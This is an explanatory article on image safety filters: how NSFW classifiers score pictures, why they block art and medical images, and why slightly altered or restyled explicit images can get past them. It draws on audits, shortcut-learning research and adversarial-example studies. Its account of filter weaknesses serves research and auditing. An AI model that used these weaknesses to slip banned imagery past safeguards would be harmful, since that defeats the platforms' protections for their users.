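# Why overcautious image safety filters are often easy to bypass

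## How an image filter decides and the two errors it makes

An image safety filter automatically decides whether people may upload, generate or see a picture. Social networks run these filters on what their users post, and the makers of image generators run them on what their models produce. Researchers use them to keep pornography out of the huge collections of web pictures they train models on. The most common kind is the NSFW classifier, named after the internet label "not safe for work", which looks mainly for nudity and sexual content.

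Image safety filters are known for being overcautious, but they are often easy to bypass. They block nude paintings, medical pictures of breast examinations and family photographs from the beach. Yet a filter that blocks a nude painting may pass an explicit photograph that someone has altered slightly, in some cases by an amount too small for a person to see. One filter can make both errors at the same setting.

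### From pixels to a verdict

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. A filter usually begins by shrinking the picture to a fixed size. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined three NSFW classifiers, two of which take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. The filter uses these numbers to compute a single score C(I) for the picture I, typically between 0 and 1. It flags the picture when C(I) > t, where t is a threshold, and otherwise lets it through. A filter that works on the image alone can't use a caption, account history or museum label.

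Someone has to choose the threshold t, and two of the classifiers in the audit use 0.7. For *open nsfw*, the classifier Yahoo released in 2016, Mahadeokar, Farfade and colleagues treat a score below 0.2 as probably safe and one above 0.8 as probably unsafe. They let whoever installs the software choose a threshold between the two. They also warn that the definition of NSFW is "subjective and contextual".

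Filters compute the score from the pixels in different ways, and the oldest approach is to count skin. The filter in Fleck and Forsyth's *Naked People Skin Filter* marks every pixel whose hue and saturation fall in the range of human skin and whose surroundings have little texture. It then enlarges the marked regions slightly and passes the picture on for closer analysis if they cover at least 30% of its area. Emon (2020), in *A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development*, proposed a lighter version that also locates faces. It flags a picture without a face if more than 38% of the pixels are skin-coloured, and a picture with a face if the face makes up less than 15% of the visible skin. Emon added the face test because earlier skin counters had wrongly flagged close-up portraits, which are nearly all skin.

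A convolutional neural network learns to score pictures from labelled examples instead of following a hand-written rule about skin. It slides small grids of weights across the picture to detect local patterns, such as edges or blotches of colour, and feeds the results into further layers that detect combinations of those patterns. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels. NudeNet, one of the filters that *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested, learned this way from roughly 160,000 pictures. Newer classifiers often use a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other, but they are trained the same way. The Freepik classifier that *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses on generated pictures was trained on 100,000 pictures with synthetic labels to assign one of four grades, from neutral to high. Such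 training never defines nudity, so the network can use any pattern that separates the labelled groups. That pattern may be a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training pictures but fails elsewhere.

Many filters are built on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. OpenAI trained it on 400 million picture-and-text pairs so that a picture's embedding would be close to the embedding of the words that describe it. A developer can leave CLIP as it is and train only a small classifier on its embeddings. LAION, an organisation that publishes picture collections, did this with a three-layer network and about 242,000 examples.

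CLIP can also be used to build a filter that needs no training of its own. The developer describes the banned concepts in words and computes their embeddings once. The filter then flags any picture whose embedding is too close to one of them. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two embeddings, divided by the product of the embeddings' magnitudes. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The image generator Stable Diffusion shipped with a filter of this type, which replaces a flagged picture with a black one. Leu and colleagues count 17 banned concepts in it and Qu and colleagues count 20, among them "nude", "sex" and "porn".

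The last design questions a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. The simplest prompt tells the model to classify the image as safe or unsafe; longer prompts spell out the rule. Qu and colleagues ran three such prompts on every picture, used a smaller language model to sort the free-text answers, and took the majority. This design has no visible threshold, but the wording of the prompt partly sets how strict the filter is. Filters are scored here by F1, which combines misses and wrong flags and reaches 1 for a perfect filter. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 0.61 on the bare prompt and 0.68 and 0.71 on the two fuller ones. It also cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per thousand pictures, which was too expensive and slow for large collections in 2024. That objection has since weakened. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits large language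 models with closing gaps in how Facebook enforces its nudity rule.

### Three rates, and why most flags can be wrong

A false positive is a permitted picture that the filter flags. A miss is a banned picture that it lets through. Both depend on a rule about what is banned, which is not always clear. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* page describes exceptions for pictures that people clearly share for medical or educational reasons or as part of a protest, so a blocked picture of a breast examination is an error by Meta's standard. The rule is less clear for paintings. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content stays unsafe in an artistic rendering, and for their benchmark they decided that it does. Three of them labelled the pictures, and their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement).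 Part of any measured error rate therefore comes from disagreement about the rule.

Three rates describe how often a filter goes wrong:

- The false positive rate is the share of permitted pictures that the filter flags.
- The miss rate is the share of banned pictures that it lets through.
- Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are banned.

Precision can be poor even when the other two measures look good. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 pictures, of which 5,000 are banned. The filter catches 95% of the banned ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

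| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Permitted | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,650 | 975,350 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 24,650 flags, 4,750 are correct, a precision of about 19%, even though the filter handles 98% of permitted pictures correctly. Permitted pictures outnumber banned ones by 199 to 1, so the 2% that are wrongly flagged far outnumber the banned pictures the filter catches. If 10% of uploads were banned pictures, the same filter would have a precision of 84%.

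The skin test in Forsyth and Fleck's *Automatic Detection of Human Nudes* (1999) marked 79.3% of 565 nudes and 11.3% of 4,289 other pictures. Its precision was as high as 48% only because nudes made up about one in nine of the test pictures. If they made up half a percent, the same test would have a precision of about 3%. Forsyth and Fleck therefore preferred to report the ratio of the two marking rates, which does not change with the share of nudes.

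A filter can have low precision, meaning that most of what it blocks is innocent, because it responds to the wrong things or because banned pictures are rare. Low precision alone is therefore not enough to show that a filter is overcautious.

Real platforms report higher precision than 19%. At the end of the first half of 2026, Meta put its precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. To match that, the filter in the example above would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, rather than the assumed 2%. The comparison is loose because Meta's figure covers most of its rules, includes decisions by human reviewers, and counts enforcement actions rather than raw flags. Meta calculates precision by relabelling samples of content it has already acted on, as its *Precision* (2025) page explains, so the figure does not measure misses.

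The same mistakes can look large or tiny depending on what they are divided by. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals was wrong, but these mistaken removals made up less than one in a thousand of everything people posted.

There is also no good public figure for the share of uploads that are banned pictures. Meta estimates the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% for the second quarter of 2026. But Meta defines prevalence on its *Sharing results* page as the percentage of times people see violating content. This excludes whatever the filters stopped before anyone saw it, so the share among uploads could be much higher.

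### What moving the threshold does

A filter flags every picture at a threshold of 0.7 that it flags at 0.8, so raising the threshold can only remove flags, including correct ones. Suppose a higher threshold in the example cuts the false positive rate from 2% to 0.5% and the catch rate from 95% to 80%. Wrong flags fall from 19,900 to 4,975 and precision rises to about 45%, but misses increase from 250 to 1,000.

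Forsyth and Fleck found the same trade-off when they made their system stricter in another way, by adding a second stage that searched the skin-coloured regions for limb-like shapes joined in plausible ways. The share of control pictures wrongly flagged fell from 11.3% to 4.2%, but the share of nudes caught also fell, from 79.3% to 42.7%. The strictest version flagged only 0.6% of the controls and caught 6.7% of the nudes. The second stage improved the ratio of right to wrong flags because it added information about shape, but the misses still rose steeply.

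In December 2024, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals were mistakes. It then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some of the most error-prone systems, and made other changes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the US fell by half. Over the same months, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed this rise partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Too much changed at once to isolate the effect of the thresholds, but higher thresholds would be expected to reduce mistaken removals and let more violent content through.

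Two filters can also balance false alarms and misses differently. In tests on hateful pictures, Qu and colleagues found that Q16, a filter built on CLIP, wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe pictures and missed 30.6% of the hateful ones. GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% and missed 14.4%. Yet 58 hateful pictures got past both filters, so GPT-4V's higher rate of false alarms did not mean it caught everything.

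If a filter flags the nude painting and passes the altered photograph, it has scored a harmless picture above a banned one. No threshold can correct this, because any threshold high enough to pass the painting also passes the photograph. The trade-off between the two errors therefore doesn't explain this case, and an explanation has to show why the scores are in the wrong order. A filter can be overcautious because its threshold is low and still be easy to bypass because it scores some banned images below harmless ones.

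### The shared-cause claim

A skin counter makes both errors because it scores colour. Forsyth and Fleck's version marked wood, desert sand, animal fur and certain foods, and it missed nudes whose skin looked washed out in the photograph. Emon concedes that detecting skin by colour does not work at all on black-and-white pictures. Skin colour is a surface feature, meaning a visible or statistical property that tends to accompany banned content but is not what makes it banned.

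The shared-cause claim extends this diagnosis to modern filters, whose features are much harder to name. It has four premises:

1. Filters score surface features.
2. Harmless pictures that have those features get flagged.
3. Banned pictures can lose those features and keep their content.
4. This accounts for much of both errors.

The first premise is true of a skin counter by design. Nobody wrote down a neural network's rule, so researchers have to infer it from how the scores behave. If the scores stayed the same when researchers changed colours, backgrounds, faces or style but left the banned content in place, that would be evidence against the premise. The premise still allows filters to respond to more than surface features. A filter that combines real signs of sexual content with features that merely tend to accompany them will still fail on pictures where one appears without the other.

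The second premise depends on which harmless pictures score high. The number of false positives is weak evidence for it, since any filter will produce plenty of them if its owner sets the threshold low enough. The premise would fail if the false positives were scattered over harmless pictures without a pattern. It would also lose much of its support if most of the supposed errors were pictures that the filter's makers had meant to ban.

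The third premise depends on alterations that don't change a human viewer's verdict. If every change that got a picture past the filter also made it unrecognisable or harmless, the filter would be right to let it through. Qu and colleagues used software to redraw unsafe photographs in the style of an oil painting, and discarded every version whose content had changed. Three classifiers generally classified fewer of the remaining images correctly as the style grew stronger, though the test used only 17 original photographs.

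The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which can be false even if the other three are true. False positives might come mainly from cautious thresholds and vague rules, while bypasses might come mainly from a general weakness of neural networks, since adversarial examples (pictures with small computed changes to their pixels) also fool classifiers that have nothing to do with nudity. The same filters would then often make both errors, but for different reasons. Two findings would count against the premise: that the features pushing harmless pictures over the threshold make no difference to whether banned ones get through, or that filters that stopped relying on those features are just as easy to bypass. The most direct support would be a single feature that, in the same filter, raises the scores of harmless pictures when added and lowers the scores of banned pictures when removed.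 Few audits are set up to find such a feature. Leu and colleagues, for example, measured only false positives, because they had no reliable collection of NSFW pictures and saw ethical problems in downloading and keeping one.

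## Surface features and why classifiers learn them

Most research on how neural networks come to rely on surface features uses ordinary object recognition, where researchers can share the images freely and people rarely disagree about the labels.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. In their simplest example, a small network is trained to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network learns to use location, so it easily sorts new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing when location no longer indicates the shape. People would expect the rule to be about shape, but location also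 fits the training pictures, as does the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars.

An overfitted network does well on its training pictures but fails on new pictures from the same source. A shortcut is harder to notice because it still works on those new pictures and fails only on pictures from other sources.

Classifiers trained on photographs also learn surface features. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that may label a green hillside with no animals on it "herd of grazing sheep". Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

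### Why training leads to shortcuts

A network can reduce its training errors by using any cue that predicts the label, even if the cue isn't the reason for the label. If most of the pornographic pictures in a training set show women and most of the safe ones don't, a woman's face helps predict which pictures in that set are labeled pornographic.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched for such cues in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. They found 322 across 233 categories. For example, about 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds show a bird feeder. That was enough for classifiers to apply the label "hummingbird" to a picture of a feeder with no bird. They also gave that label to some pictures of bees on a feeder, even though ImageNet has a category for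 bees.

A classifier can also rely on a cue because it is easier to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour partly predicted the label. When the circle was larger than the square, the network relied on the circle's colour more than the best possible classifier would, even when the square's colour was more predictive.

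They also worked out the trade-off mathematically for a simplified network with one hidden layer. The network relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

where a is a feature's availability and μ measures how well it separates the two classes. A feature that gives the right answer 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The worse feature therefore takes over once it is about 1.24 times as available as the better one. A purely linear network has no such bias towards available features.

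The effect also appears in more natural pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background, water or land, usually matched the bird. The networks made many mistakes on birds in front of the wrong background. They made fewer when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. Predictivity and availability are also linked. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label grows stronger.

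If this carries over to NSFW classifiers, bare skin is a likely shortcut. It often covers much of the picture and has a distinctive colour, while the details that distinguish a medical examination from pornography may be small.

Ordinary tests rarely expose a shortcut because developers usually split one collection of pictures at random into training and test sets, so a cue that predicts the label in one set also predicts it in the other. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that a version of CLIP, further trained on ImageNet, had tied to the wrong category. To check their findings, they generated 1,000 pictures for each of several prompts. The model recognised every peafowl when the prompt asked for a peafowl alone. When the prompt added firemen, it recognised only 5.3% and labelled 93.4% of the pictures "fire truck". A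 test set would reveal this error only if it contained pictures of peafowl next to firemen.

This matters for image filters because many of them use CLIP. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts, so a larger dataset does not solve the problem by itself. An NSFW classifier can therefore score well on held-out pictures from its own dataset and still depend on the wrong features.

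### The debate over texture and shape

The best-known claim about what image classifiers rely on is that they favor texture, the fine repeated pattern of a surface such as fur, over shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 categories using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on a category.

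Excluding answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

The training pictures seemed to be partly responsible for the reliance on texture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet that replaced each picture's texture with the style of a random painting, the share of its answers that matched shape rather than texture rose to 81%. Networks have little need to learn overall shape to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right category among its top five predictions for 70% of those pictures, compared with 10% on the repainted version.

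Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the supposed texture also included colour and pieces of outline, and that style transfer had applied it to the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already provided experimental support for the objection about the background. The researchers turned the background white and then gradually restored it, and ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as they did so.

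Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time, rather than setting features against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture by smoothing the pictures and removed colour by converting them to greyscale. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. Twenty people and the networks classified the same 800 pictures. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

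| | Texture weakened | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture. Modern training reduced that dependence considerably, and CLIP's results were close to people's in every column.

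This method has weaknesses too, because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling adds artificial edges. A ResNet-50 also already classified most of the 800 pictures with high confidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the method doesn't fully account for fine texture. But their results also count against a strong texture bias. They measured ResNet-50's preference for texture at 0.77 on the old mixed pictures and at 0.49 on a new set with clearer examples of shape and texture, where 0.5 means no preference. People also struggled with the old pictures and showed low agreement about which texture they saw (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29).

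So the claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture has not held up well. The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that some networks recognise objects from local pieces and make little use of how the pieces fit together, and that their accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't reveal this. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested networks on pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged as a wolf in one picture, for example, and as an elephant in the other. A network scored only if it named both correctly. Two of the networks had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%), but the first, trained on category labels, scored 24% on the pairs, and the second, SigLIP, trained like CLIP on pictures paired with text, scored 78%. Training on repainted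 pictures, which had raised the share of shape answers so much, barely changed this score.

None of this shows which features an NSFW classifier uses. Burgert and colleagues found that the features a network depends on vary with the subject of the images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Researchers therefore have to test filters directly to learn which features they use.

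Local features are also not always surface features. A nipple is a local shape, but it is also part of what a nudity rule covers. If a filter that detects one misclassifies the image, it does so because it ignores the rest of the picture.

### Three kinds of feature

Three kinds of feature can mislead a filter: irrelevant cues, relevant properties that aren't enough to show whether an image is unsafe, and fine pixel patterns that people don't notice. Calling them all superficial hides the differences between them.

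Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw the line between irrelevant and relevant features for text classifiers. They use two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if someone changed the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label.

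A director's name in a film review is low in both necessity and sufficiency, because removing "Spielberg" doesn't make a positive review negative. The word "not" is often necessary, since removing it can reverse a sentence's meaning. But it isn't sufficient, because you can't tell what the sentence means from that word alone.

A woman's face is a surface feature that an image filter should ignore. A banned picture is still banned if someone crops the face out, and a photograph of a kitchen is still harmless if someone adds one.

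Nudity, like the word "not" in a sentence, can change the right answer without determining it alone. Suppose a rule bans nudity except in art and medicine. Putting clothes on the person in a banned picture would make the picture acceptable, but the rule also allows a nude in a painting or a clinic. A filter should therefore detect nudity and consider it together with the rest of the picture.

Irrelevant features and necessary ones need different tests. To find out whether a filter relies on faces, a researcher can swap the face and see whether the score changes. Removing nudity would be a misleading test, because the score ought to fall when the nudity disappears. The researcher has to keep the nudity and change the setting instead. The remedies also differ. Joshi and colleagues found that methods for removing features from a text model's internal representation work for irrelevant features,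 but significantly hurt performance when the feature is necessary.

The distinction also limits what the shared-cause claim can explain. An irrelevant cue can cause both errors because it can be present in a harmless picture and absent from a banned one. Under the rule above, nudity can't cause both, because removing it from a banned picture removes the reason for the ban, and a filter that then passes the picture is correct. Ignoring context explains why a filter that detects nudity blocks paintings, but not why it passes a slightly altered explicit photograph.

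Fine pixel patterns might explain why these filters are easy to bypass. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that pictures contain patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. They define a feature f as a function that turns a picture x into a number, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after the most damaging small change to each picture's pixel values. A feature that is useful but not robust helps classify ordinary pictures, but a change too small to see can make it indicate the wrong label.

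To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training picture slightly so that an existing classifier put it in a randomly chosen category, then relabelled it with that category. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled, since a picture that plainly shows a dog might carry the label "cat". Yet a new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. Because the new labels were random, the network could have learned very little from what a person sees in the training pictures. It must have learned mainly from the faint patterns that the alterations added, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

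The faint patterns are surface features, but the experiment did not involve nudity and does not show that these patterns cause false positives on paintings or medical pictures.

Surface features don't explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one network rather than a predictive pattern in the data. If most bypasses worked this way, surface features would not be the main cause. The boundary between surface features and visible ones is also blurred. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that patterns that look meaningless often depend on the same underlying patterns as robust features, so some apparent noise may be related to something visible.

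### A sausage, a nude and a scar

Suppose a filter is meant to ban nudity except in art and medicine, but it flags a sausage, a Renaissance nude and a mastectomy scar.

The sausage image contains no nudity, so the filter must be responding to something unrelated to the ban. The most likely causes are the sausage's colour and rounded shape, since Forsyth and Fleck's skin test also marked certain foods. Fine pixel patterns could contribute too, though nobody could tell by looking at the image. A better nudity detector would correct this mistake without using context.

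A perfect nudity detector would still flag the Renaissance nude. To classify it correctly, the filter has to recognise that the picture is a painting and give that enough weight. Flagging it is a mistake only because the rule has an exception for art. Under a rule without one, like that of Qu and colleagues, flagging it might be correct.

The scar is harder to classify because, after a double mastectomy, the picture may show no breast or nipple. Whether it counts as nudity then depends on how the rule defines nudity. The filter could be responding to bare skin, a woman's face or a bare female chest. Testing a picture of a man's chest with a similar scar would help separate these possibilities. If the filter flags that picture too, skin is the more likely cause. If not, the researcher can crop out the woman's face and see whether the result changes. Flagging the scar could therefore reflect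 reliance on an irrelevant cue, a failure to use the medical context, or both.

### A toy filter

A filter with just two inputs is enough to show how one badly chosen weight can cause both errors. Let content be 1 if a picture contains what the rule bans and 0 if it doesn't. Let the surface cue run from 0 to 1, standing for something like the amount of skin-coloured area. The filter computes

score = content + 3 × surface cue

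and flags any picture that scores 2 or more. The last column of the table shows what happens if the weights are 3 for content and 1 for the cue instead.

| Picture | Content | Surface cue | Score with weights 1 and 3 | Score with weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical banned picture | 1 | 0.9 | 3.7, flagged | 3.9, flagged |
| Typical harmless picture | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3, passed | 0.1, passed |
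| Harmless nude | 0 | 0.9 | 2.7, flagged | 0.9, passed |
| Banned picture with its cue reduced | 1 | 0.3 | 1.9, passed | 3.3, flagged |

Both sets of weights classify the typical pictures correctly. If the training and test pictures are all like the first two rows, the filter's accuracy gives its developers no reason to suspect the weights. The two sets give different results only on pictures that have the cue without the content, or the content without the cue.

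No threshold would make the original filter handle both pictures correctly, because the threshold would have to be above 2.7 to pass the harmless nude and 1.9 or lower to catch the altered picture.

More generally, let v be the weight on content and w the weight on the cue. The banned picture scores v + 0.3w and the nude scores 0.9w, so the banned picture scores higher only if v is greater than 0.6w. The original weights fail this test because 1 is less than 1.8. Setting v = 3 and w = 1 passes it, because 3 is greater than 0.6. Every harmless picture then scores at most 1 and every banned picture at least 3, so a threshold of 2 correctly classifies any picture the toy filter could receive.

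Unlike real filters, the toy filter measures content perfectly. A real network has to infer the content from the same pixels that carry the cue. If it has never learned to tell a medical examination from pornography, it has no good content score to give more weight to, and reducing the weight on skin would mostly make it miss more pornography.

A real filter also combines many cues. Skin colour might push the harmless nude over the threshold, while a separately weighted fine pixel pattern lets the altered photograph through. In that case, removing skin colour from the score would not fix the bypass.

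## What nudity filters respond to

The first premise is easy to check for the oldest nudity filters, because their designers chose the surface feature themselves. Jones and Rehg, in *Statistical Color Models with Application to Skin Detection*, took 13,640 photographs from the web, marked the skin in them by hand, and counted how often each colour appeared on skin and elsewhere. Their detector treats a pixel as skin when

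P(colour | skin) / P(colour | not skin) ≥ Θ

where Θ sets how much more common the colour has to be on skin than on other things. Almost no colour is unique to skin. About 97% of the colours that appeared on skin also appeared elsewhere, but usually at a different rate, so the best version of the detector could mark about 80% of skin pixels and only 8.5% of the others.

Jones and Rehg classified whole pictures with a small neural network that took seven numbers as input. Five summarised the detector's output, such as the share of skin pixels and the size of the largest patch. The other two were the picture's height and width, which they included because they had noticed that adult pictures often have the proportions of a standing or reclining figure. The network caught 85.8% of adult pictures and flagged 7.5% of harmless ones. With a stricter threshold, it caught 75% of adult pictures and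 flagged 4.2% of harmless ones. Forsyth and Fleck's search for limbs caught 42.7% at the same false positive rate, though on different test pictures. Crude surface features can evidently work very well on ordinary pictures, so it is plausible that a trained network would rely on them.

The colour rule failed on swimwear because a person in a small swimsuit shows almost as much skin as a naked one. Forsyth (2002), in *Categorization of Images*, pointed out that Jones and Rehg's program couldn't tell the two apart, or tell human skin from a dog's. Its most common false positive was a close-up of a face. The detector also tended to miss skin when lighting left it in shadow or strongly coloured. Forsyth and Fleck's program flagged 12 of 20 photographs of desserts, a higher share than it flagged of nudes.

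The evidence that these detectors failed on darker skin is much weaker. Forsyth and Fleck wrote that their filter seemed to work equally well on all races, and they had used extra pictures to tune it to do so. But most of the nudes they tested were white, and they based the claim on just 58 pictures of faces and clothed people.

Google's image search filter still used skin colour in 2006, when Rowley, Jing and Baluja described it in *Large Scale Image-Based Adult-Content Filtering*. They kept Jones and Rehg's colour model and added measures of texture, straight lines and clutter, along with a face detector to avoid flagging portraits as nudes. The filter caught about half of the adult pictures when it wrongly flagged 10% of the others, and 90% when it wrongly flagged 35%. Many of the adult pictures it missed were greyscale photographs or cartoons, which have no realistic skin colour.

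### An audit of three learned filters

Modern filters have no written rule to inspect, so Leu and colleagues ran three of them on harmless pictures to see what they flagged. NSFW-CNN is a convolutional network that scores each picture in five categories (porn, hentai, sexy, drawings and neutral) and flags it if the porn score is above 0.7. The other two, LAION's small classifier and the filter that shipped with Stable Diffusion, are built on CLIP.

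Leu and colleagues used 11,106 pictures of people from Conceptual Captions, which Google collected automatically from the web, and 11,628 from MSCOCO, a Microsoft collection. Other researchers had already labelled the people by perceived gender and skin tone, and Leu and colleagues kept only pictures in which everyone had the same label. As a control, they added 11,685 pictures from PASS, a collection without people. They treated every picture as harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive. The table gives the percentage of pictures flagged.

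| Filter | No people | Women, Conceptual Captions | Men, Conceptual Captions | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09 | 1.25 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| LAION classifier | 0.009 | 18.53 | 0.66 | 5.12 | 0.80 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 1.12 | 5.55 | 4.11 | 1.25 | 1.24 |

The audit lists NSFW-CNN's flag rate for pictures without people as 0.397%, but 10 flags out of 11,685 pictures is 0.09%. With the corrected rate, all three filters flagged pictures of men more often than pictures without people.

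The LAION classifier stands out because it flagged women's pictures in Conceptual Captions 28 times as often as men's, and flagged only one picture in the control set. Women appeared in 36% of the Conceptual Captions pictures but in about 94% of those it flagged. Using it to clean that collection would raise the ratio of men's pictures to women's from 1.75 to about 2.1. Leu and colleagues looked through the flagged pictures and found that most of the women were doing ordinary things, such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Many of the relatively few men flagged had features that people associate with femininity or gender nonconformity.

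On MSCOCO, the Stable Diffusion filter flagged women and men at almost the same rate, but it also flagged over 1% of the pictures without people. It and the LAION classifier use the same type of CLIP image encoder, which their developers left unchanged, so the LAION classifier's large gender gap probably comes from the small network that LAION added and the examples used to train it. Women may have been more common in the NSFW examples than in the safe ones, but outsiders can't easily check this because LAION did not explain how it chose the examples.

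A gap between women and men doesn't prove that a filter responds to gender itself. Web pictures of women may show more bare skin or frame the body more closely, and Leu and colleagues did not match the pictures for clothing or pose. Some of the flags may also have been correct, since nobody checked that every picture was harmless and the audit describes some of the flagged ones as having a more sexually explicit tone. Both could account for part of the 18.5%. They seem less likely to explain the whole gap, because most of the flagged pictures looked ordinary and the LAION classifier also flagged women about six times as often as men on MSCOCO.

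The groups were also unequal in size, but this can't explain the gender gap. With 4,037 pictures of women from Conceptual Captions, chance would typically shift the 18.5% by only about one percentage point. The results for skin tone are weaker. All three filters flagged people with lighter skin more often, and the LAION classifier's rates on Conceptual Captions were 8.4% for lighter skin and 1.9% for darker skin. But there were about eight times as many pictures of people with lighter skin, and NSFW-CNN's rate for darker skin in that collection comes from a single flagged picture. The audit also doesn't break down the skin-tone results by gender, so a different mix of women and men could explain some of the difference.

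The results for age are harder to interpret because the audit's text and table are inconsistent about which filters flagged children most often. Many of the wrongly flagged pictures of children showed babies in nappies or without clothes, which suggests that the filters still respond partly to bare skin.

### What the heatmaps showed

Leu and colleagues then made heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture according to how much it influenced the score. They used a different method for each type of network.

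The analysis of NSFW-CNN used Grad-CAM, a method that uses values from inside the network. The last layers of a convolutional network produce a stack of coarse grids, each recording where one learned pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how much the porn score would change if each value in a grid rose slightly, and uses the average as that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, drops any negative values and stretches the result over the picture. The result shows limited detail because the final grids in NSFW-CNN's type of network have only 8 by 8 cells, each covering a block of the picture about 37 pixels wide.

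For the two CLIP filters, they used RISE, which needs only the filter's output. RISE makes many copies of a picture, hides random regions in each, and runs the filter on all of them. A pixel's importance is the average score of the copies in which it is visible. Suppose a filter gives a picture 0.9 when a woman's face is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden, and half of the copies hide the face. Pixels in the face then average 0.9 and pixels elsewhere average about 0.55, so the face stands out.

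The heatmaps of wrongly flagged pictures had several themes:

- For NSFW-CNN, the influential regions were often hands, women's faces, or the mouths and faces of people eating.
- For the LAION classifier, they were faces in almost every picture. In one picture, a woman stood next to a man who was showing much more skin, and the influential region was her face.
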